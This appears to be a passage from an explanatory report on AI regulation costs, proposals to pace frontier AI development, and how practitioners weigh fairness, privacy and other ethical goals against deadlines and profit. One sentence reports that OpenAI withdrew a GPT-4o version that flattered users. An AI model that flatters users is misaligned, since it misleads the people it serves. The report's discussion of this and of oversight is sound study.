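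The study behind the Commission's figures also estimated the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to ensure that all its products meet the rules. A company starting from nothing would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. With 40 products, the set-up cost would be roughly €5,000–8,000 per product. A start-up that had spent €170,000 on its only product would pay more to set up the system than it had spent on the product. A medical device maker that already has such procedures might pay very little.

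The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often criticises technology regulation, predicted in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that most AI isn't high-risk and that many companies already do some of the required work. All these estimates are based on the first draft of the law. The final version lets the smallest companies use a simpler quality management system, which should lower their fixed costs.

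Nobody can check the forecasts yet because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay gives small companies more time to prepare, but it puts those that prepared early at a disadvantage, since they have already paid for work that their competitors can put off. It also leaves job applicants and others without the protection for longer.

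### AI developers ask for a shared slower pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that made the same competition argument about the speed of AI development. It said that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for slowing down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) stresses that the letter didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

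The signatories included senior figures such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Fortune (2026) later put the total at more than 1,300. One count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that only about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Signing was also a much smaller sacrifice for them than slowing down would be. According to Fortune, Anthropic had already said in June that it would support a pause only if several leading companies in different countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

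The companies can't easily solve this by private agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, since such deals usually hurt customers. Each company would also need proof that the others were keeping their promises. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and commits Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors do.

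In November he suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The aim is to keep AI from building ever better versions of itself faster than people can understand them. As described, the rule wouldn't stop the company from selling the model, so it would mainly slow research.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and they call the estimates highly uncertain. They favour a longer wait. In their model, Anthropic's six-week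 delay in training delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues.

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days. Amodei recommended a longer one, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. If that is right, it supports his argument for a law, since even a company that wants a longer wait won't adopt one alone. Amodei said the period might increase over time.

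David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him as saying that large AI companies can absorb such fixed costs, but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

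His objection applies better to some parts of Amodei's plan than to others. Risk assessments and outside audits could cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, but the waiting period would not affect a small company unless it was building frontier models. Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier AI, so the burden on smaller companies depends on where Congress sets the threshold. A high threshold would spare them, but as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter.

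Even if the rules exempt small companies, it is reasonable to worry that a leading company supports them out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A shared speed limit could help the leader by making it harder for others to catch up, but the waiting period would also stop the leader from immediately using its best model to increase its lead. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by having an independent agency set the thresholds and by publishing what the rules cost companies of different sizes.

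## How do practitioners choose when the goals conflict?

Most practitioners who have described these conflicts to researchers didn't really weigh the goals against each other. They met the deadline or built what the client asked for, and did ethical work if there was time left. More deliberate methods exist, but somebody still has to decide how much each goal is worth.

### Ignore the problem, disclose it or delay

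Boufaied and Nguyen asked their 26 interviewees how they balanced fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, and sorted the answers into three groups:

| Approach to fairness | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out of the decision | 16 | Worked on performance or the deadline, and dealt with fairness only if the client required it |
| Treated it as negotiable | 6 | Delivered on time and told the supervisor or customer what was unresolved, or asked for more time if the problem was serious |
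| Treated it as a core value | 4 | Extended the deadline until they had checked fairness |

An AI engineer in the largest group said that when her team needed more time, it talked to the client, but it didn't measure fairness because its main concern was performance. A developer said there had been no trade-off, since nobody had required fairness. At the other extreme, a consultant said she would extend a deadline if she couldn't guarantee that the data were fair.

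Delivering on time and disclosing the gap is a reasonable compromise for a team that can't move its deadline. The customer can then limit how it uses the model or pay for a fix. But if the customer is a bank, its loan applicants probably won't hear about the gap.

The counts are rough because two people appear as examples of both the first group and the second, and because answers changed with the question. One software engineer, for example, put fairness ahead of missing features but behind usability. When the choice was between fairness and features, 16 people put features first, five put fairness first or gave both equal weight, three ignored fairness, and two decided case by case.

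Some of the 16 may also have had little reason to worry about discrimination. The interviewee who called fairness "the last priority" had earlier defined it as a model working equally well across regions and weather conditions. Ignoring that kind of fairness might make a product worse in some places, but this is different from ignoring bias in a loan model.

Twelve of the 26 people did little or no fairness evaluation. Only three reported using fairness measures, such as demographic parity. Many of the others relied on ordinary performance measures like accuracy, which can look fine even when a system treats one group much worse, as with Amsterdam's Smart Check. At least 23 people therefore described a trade-off between fairness and other goals without reporting that they had measured fairness directly. They predicted that fairness would require giving up too much, but had little chance of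 finding out whether they were wrong.

Measuring the trade-off doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. One data science manager used several fairness measures and plotted a Pareto frontier. He was still among the 16, and said his company would give fairness low priority unless somebody made it a product requirement.

A company's official priorities can determine in advance which goal takes precedence in a conflict. Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber (2025) interviewed six people at four Swedish AI companies for *Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems*. All four companies named reliability, efficient use of resources and meeting the client's needs as priorities. Only one named fairness, and only one named explainability. Accuracy and explainability conflicted at three of the companies, so at least two faced that conflict without having named explainability as a priority.

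### Who actually decides?

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 US product managers who used generative AI in their work or built it into products. Most saw themselves as guardrails who applied standards set by senior leaders, rather than gatekeepers who decided whether a product went ahead. Engineers and ethics staff often assume that product managers make that decision. Some managers assumed that another team was handling ethics. One trusted that his colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible, because so many teams had to look at a product before its release.

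If the engineers leave a problem to the product manager, the product manager leaves it to the executives, and the executives think the compliance team has dealt with it, the product can reach customers without anyone having decided to accept the risk. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found similar reasoning among people building AI to combat human trafficking. A technology developer said that ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology, and an investigator said that, after several rounds of checking, it was up to the courts.

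Product managers can take some ethical steps without permission. Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, and 38% had asked about the limitations of a model or its data. Only 30% had tested for bias, 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Bias tests and audits usually need money and other people's time, and product managers who delay a launch may hurt their own careers. One said that promotions were closely tied to shipping products.

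Company support seems to matter most for the expensive practices. Smith and colleagues found that clear incentives were associated with bias testing, audits and adversarial testing, but not significantly with protecting privacy or documenting data and models. They also report that a company policy on generative AI made adversarial testing 14 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14 would imply about 43% of people with one, or about nine times as many. The policy itself may have had a smaller effect, because companies that take safety seriously may be more likely both to write policies and to run tests. Only about half of the respondents were product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing, where few people would be expected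 to do adversarial testing.

### How ethics staff get changes into products

Ethics staff usually have more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. *Minimum Viable Ethics* draws on interviews with 26 people at eight companies. One team had added a fairness measure to its company's product-testing platform, but a team member said getting people to act on it was a separate problem. An applied scientist brought in before a major launch was told the product would ship in three months whatever the team found.

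Three arguments helped them get changes made:

- **The law requires it.** This worked best. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives.
- **It makes the product better.** A chatbot that makes things up is less useful as well as less responsible. Staff at social media companies looked for fixes that would keep users on the platform or even increase their activity.
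- **There is a crisis.** During elections or after bad publicity, product teams gave ethics staff much more freedom. Some of the changes lasted. One engineer's method for sorting sensitive content in high-risk periods grew into a broader project.

These arguments don't help much when the goals conflict. If fairness also improves the product, or the law requires it, the team doesn't have to choose. One manager said there was "virtually no way" to get the work done when there was no near-term legal risk and a strong trade-off between fairness and product results.

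The product-quality argument also works badly for small groups, because teams judge quality by how many users a change affects. One engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because there was too little of it to help the team meet its main targets. Relying on legal arguments can also leave fewer staff for other work. Several interviewees said their teams had moved towards compliance, leaving too few people to work on explainability and users' control over their experience.

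Many disputes ended in a compromise. The product team that refused to restrict a feature it wanted to sell did accept stricter limits on other parts of the system. Other teams agreed to make the essential fixes before launch and the rest in later releases. Delaying fixes is sensible if somebody checks that they happen. Otherwise, a temporary patch can become permanent. One company introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems there.

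Not all ethics staff wanted the final say. Several saw their job as giving product teams good information. One was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

### Winning over senior leaders

Deng and colleagues identify four ways staff try to win leaders' support. They can make the work quicker and easier, point to long-term profit and reputation, show that customers want it, or warn about current and future regulation. Warnings about regulation work particularly well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. Explainability work gained support at some companies once teams could show that customers wanted it.

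Profit is a common argument for ethical practice, but according to several studies in the review, it produces superficial compliance. The studies describe companies that used fairness tools mainly for public relations, or adopted ethical practices only where these suited the business. A manager who funds a bias audit to impress customers has a reason to choose one that will find nothing embarrassing. Managers may also withdraw their support if the promised sales don't arrive, which is a risk because the evidence that ethical practice raises revenue is weak.

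However, an audit that the marketing department pays for can still reveal a serious fault, and staff who refuse to make a financial case for an audit may not get one. The profit argument seems safest when the work changes the product itself and someone outside the sales team checks the result. It is riskier for a certificate or a set of published principles, which can attract the same publicity whether or not the product improves.

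### Is there a way around the conflict?

A team should check whether two goals actually conflict before choosing between them. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One called the trade-off between privacy and usefulness a challenge they were "always dealing with". But another described analysing genetic data held by institutions around the world without any institution handing over its data. The method also made the analysis faster because it split the work between many computers.

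Other CSIRO staff avoided the conflict by using artificial data or choosing data with no privacy concerns. But a team that works only with such data may never attempt a useful medical project. Some conflicts were harder to avoid. For example, finding out who was responsible for a failure could require sensitive information that the organisations involved didn't want to share.

### Two methods, two different answers

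If the conflict remains, a team can plot its options and look for the Pareto frontier, or it can set a minimum standard and choose the best model that meets it. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a hospital is choosing a model to decide which patients should get a follow-up call. It has three candidates, and measures fairness as the gap in recall between two groups of patients:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall in group A | Recall in group B | Gap |
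|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 91% | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Y | 89% | 86% | 81% | 5 points |
| Z | 84% | 77% | 75% | 2 points |

All three models are on the frontier for accuracy and the gap, so the plot alone doesn't show which is best. Moving from X to Y lowers accuracy by 2 points and narrows the gap by 7. Moving from Y to Z lowers accuracy by 5 points and narrows the gap by only 3. If the hospital would give up one point of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point, it should choose Y. Y remains the best choice if the hospital would give up anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7 points of accuracy for each point of the gap, so people who disagree about the exact amount may still agree on the model.

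Suppose the hospital instead sets a maximum gap of 3 points and picks the most accurate model that meets it. Only Z qualifies. Compared with Y, Z makes 50 more mistakes per 1,000 patients and, in both groups, finds fewer of the patients who need a call. In group B, which the rule was presumably meant to protect, recall falls from 81% to 75%.

A standard requiring recall of at least 80% in each group would avoid this, because only Y would pass. The choice of what to plot matters just as much. On a plot of recall in group A against recall in group B, Z isn't on the frontier, because Y is better for both groups.

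Minimum standards make most sense when no gain elsewhere should justify a worse result, for instance because the law sets a limit or people could die. Deng and colleagues cite studies of leading companies that require AI tools to meet risk thresholds before deployment. Standards can also be qualitative. After withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good.

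The weakness of a minimum standard is that models get no credit for exceeding it. If the hospital allowed a gap of up to 5 points, it would choose Y over a model with 88.9% accuracy and a gap of only 1 point. Most people would probably think it worth losing a tenth of a point of accuracy to close nearly all of the gap. A team can reduce this problem by using the standard to remove unacceptable models and then comparing the rest on a plot.

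Both methods need precise measurements. If the hospital tested each model on 200 patients from each group who needed a call, each measured gap would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the difference between a 2-point gap and a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 1.5 points would take about 5,500 such patients from each group.

A team should also choose its measure and its limit before it sees the results. Deng and colleagues mention a study in which many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

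### A named person and a written reason

Neither method determines who sets the price or the limit. Naming a person to do this keeps everyone from assuming that somebody else has decided. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, the companies with the most established procedures required specific people to review and approve a product at several stages before release.

The named person needs the authority to delay the product. If their bonus depends on launching it on time, the company has in effect already decided against a delay. An ethics specialist with no power over the product may take the blame for a launch they advised against. One solution is to let a senior manager from outside the product team decide, after hearing from both the team and the ethics staff.

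Written reasons let other people check the decision. The hospital could record that it chose Y over X because it considered a gap of 5 points instead of 12 worth 20 more mistakes per 1,000 patients, and that it would measure the gap again after six months. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* recommends that teams identify conflicts early, decide how much weight each goal deserves, and document their justification.

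Many teams don't keep such records. Ten of Boufaied and Nguyen's 26 interviewees said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and some relied entirely on meetings. If the people who attended those meetings leave the organisation, the remaining staff may not know whether the team accepted a gap on purpose or failed to notice it.

Records can influence the decision if someone reads them. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, senior leaders sometimes questioned whether a team had picked only its most flattering data. But a document showing that a company knew about a problem and launched anyway could be damaging in court, so some managers may prefer not to write such problems down. A company that wants honest records will have to tell staff clearly that it would rather know about problems than not.

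### Whose priorities count?

How much weight the hospital gives to closing the gap is a value judgement. Technical skill doesn't make the developers' judgement better than the patients', and the two groups may well have different priorities. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 743 people chosen to represent the US population, 755 people who do paid tasks online, and 175 AI practitioners. On average, the practitioners considered responsible AI values less important than the representative sample did, and they emphasised different ones. Women and Black respondents considered these values more important than other respondents did. Politically liberal respondents were more likely to prioritise fairness, but those who had experienced discrimination were not.

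In the hospital example, a difference like this could change which model is chosen. Developers would choose X if they were willing to give up only 0.2 points of accuracy to close the gap by one point, while patients would choose Y if they were willing to give up a whole point. The survey covered general values rather than a choice between real models, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy either group would give up.

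Practitioners also disagree with each other, even when they share a goal. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed two people who had worked on tools for law enforcement. One thought protecting data "at all costs" hindered the fight against trafficking, and was willing to combine as much personal data as possible. The other saw the benefits of linking data but thought identifying individuals was far riskier, and considered the resulting limits on investigations "completely justified for human rights".

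Consulting people outside the development team doesn't always settle the matter. Another team was building a tool to help identify exploited workers, and considered adding photographs to distinguish people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers rejected it because they thought the photographs could put workers in too much danger. The developers may have been right, but the frontline staff knew the work better, and the workers would have borne the risk.

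Letting the public vote would also be a problem, because if group B makes up 10% of the hospital's patients, the other 90% could choose X, which works best for them. The hospital could instead ask patients from each group which errors they fear most, then explain publicly how it used their answers. But consulting people may not affect the decision if they have no power over it. Amsterdam went ahead with the Smart Check pilot even though its Participation Council had asked it to abandon the project.

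### When staff disagree with their employer

An employee who loses an argument about ethics can accept the decision, keep arguing, leave, or go public. Many seem to start by asking whether the plan is legal. *An AI ethics ‘David and Goliath’* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of 21 AI practitioners, many of whom put ethics second to the law or called it "nice to have". Putting the law first makes disagreement less likely, but it doesn't help with harms that the law doesn't cover.

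The best-known dispute involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google told her to withdraw it or remove her name. Google's head of AI said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", while Gebru said the company was trying to stifle criticism. She left in December 2020. Google says she resigned, but she says it fired her. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, lost her job a few months later. Both women's jobs included studying the company's ethical problems, so colleagues with less secure positions could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to stay quiet.

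Ryan and colleagues recommend ethics ombudsmen and review committees, as well as an independent watchdog and trustworthy organisations to support whistle-blowers. An ombudsman inside the company can often act sooner because they can see a product before its release, but they depend on the company for their job. An outside body is more independent but may hear about a problem only after it has caused harm. Two studies in Deng and colleagues' review also call for ways to raise concerns externally, though it remains unclear how non-profits or journalists could best help.

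Most disagreements are probably much quieter than Gebru's. One developer in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study was building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, and decided that doing it responsibly meant spending time with its intended users. The fellowship paying for the work provided neither the resources nor the contacts. The developer lost motivation and never finished the prototype. Another participant objected that a system prioritising only women and children can never treat a man as highly vulnerable, and proposed a different model, but few people used it. A company that counted only resignations and formal complaints would probably miss disagreements like these.
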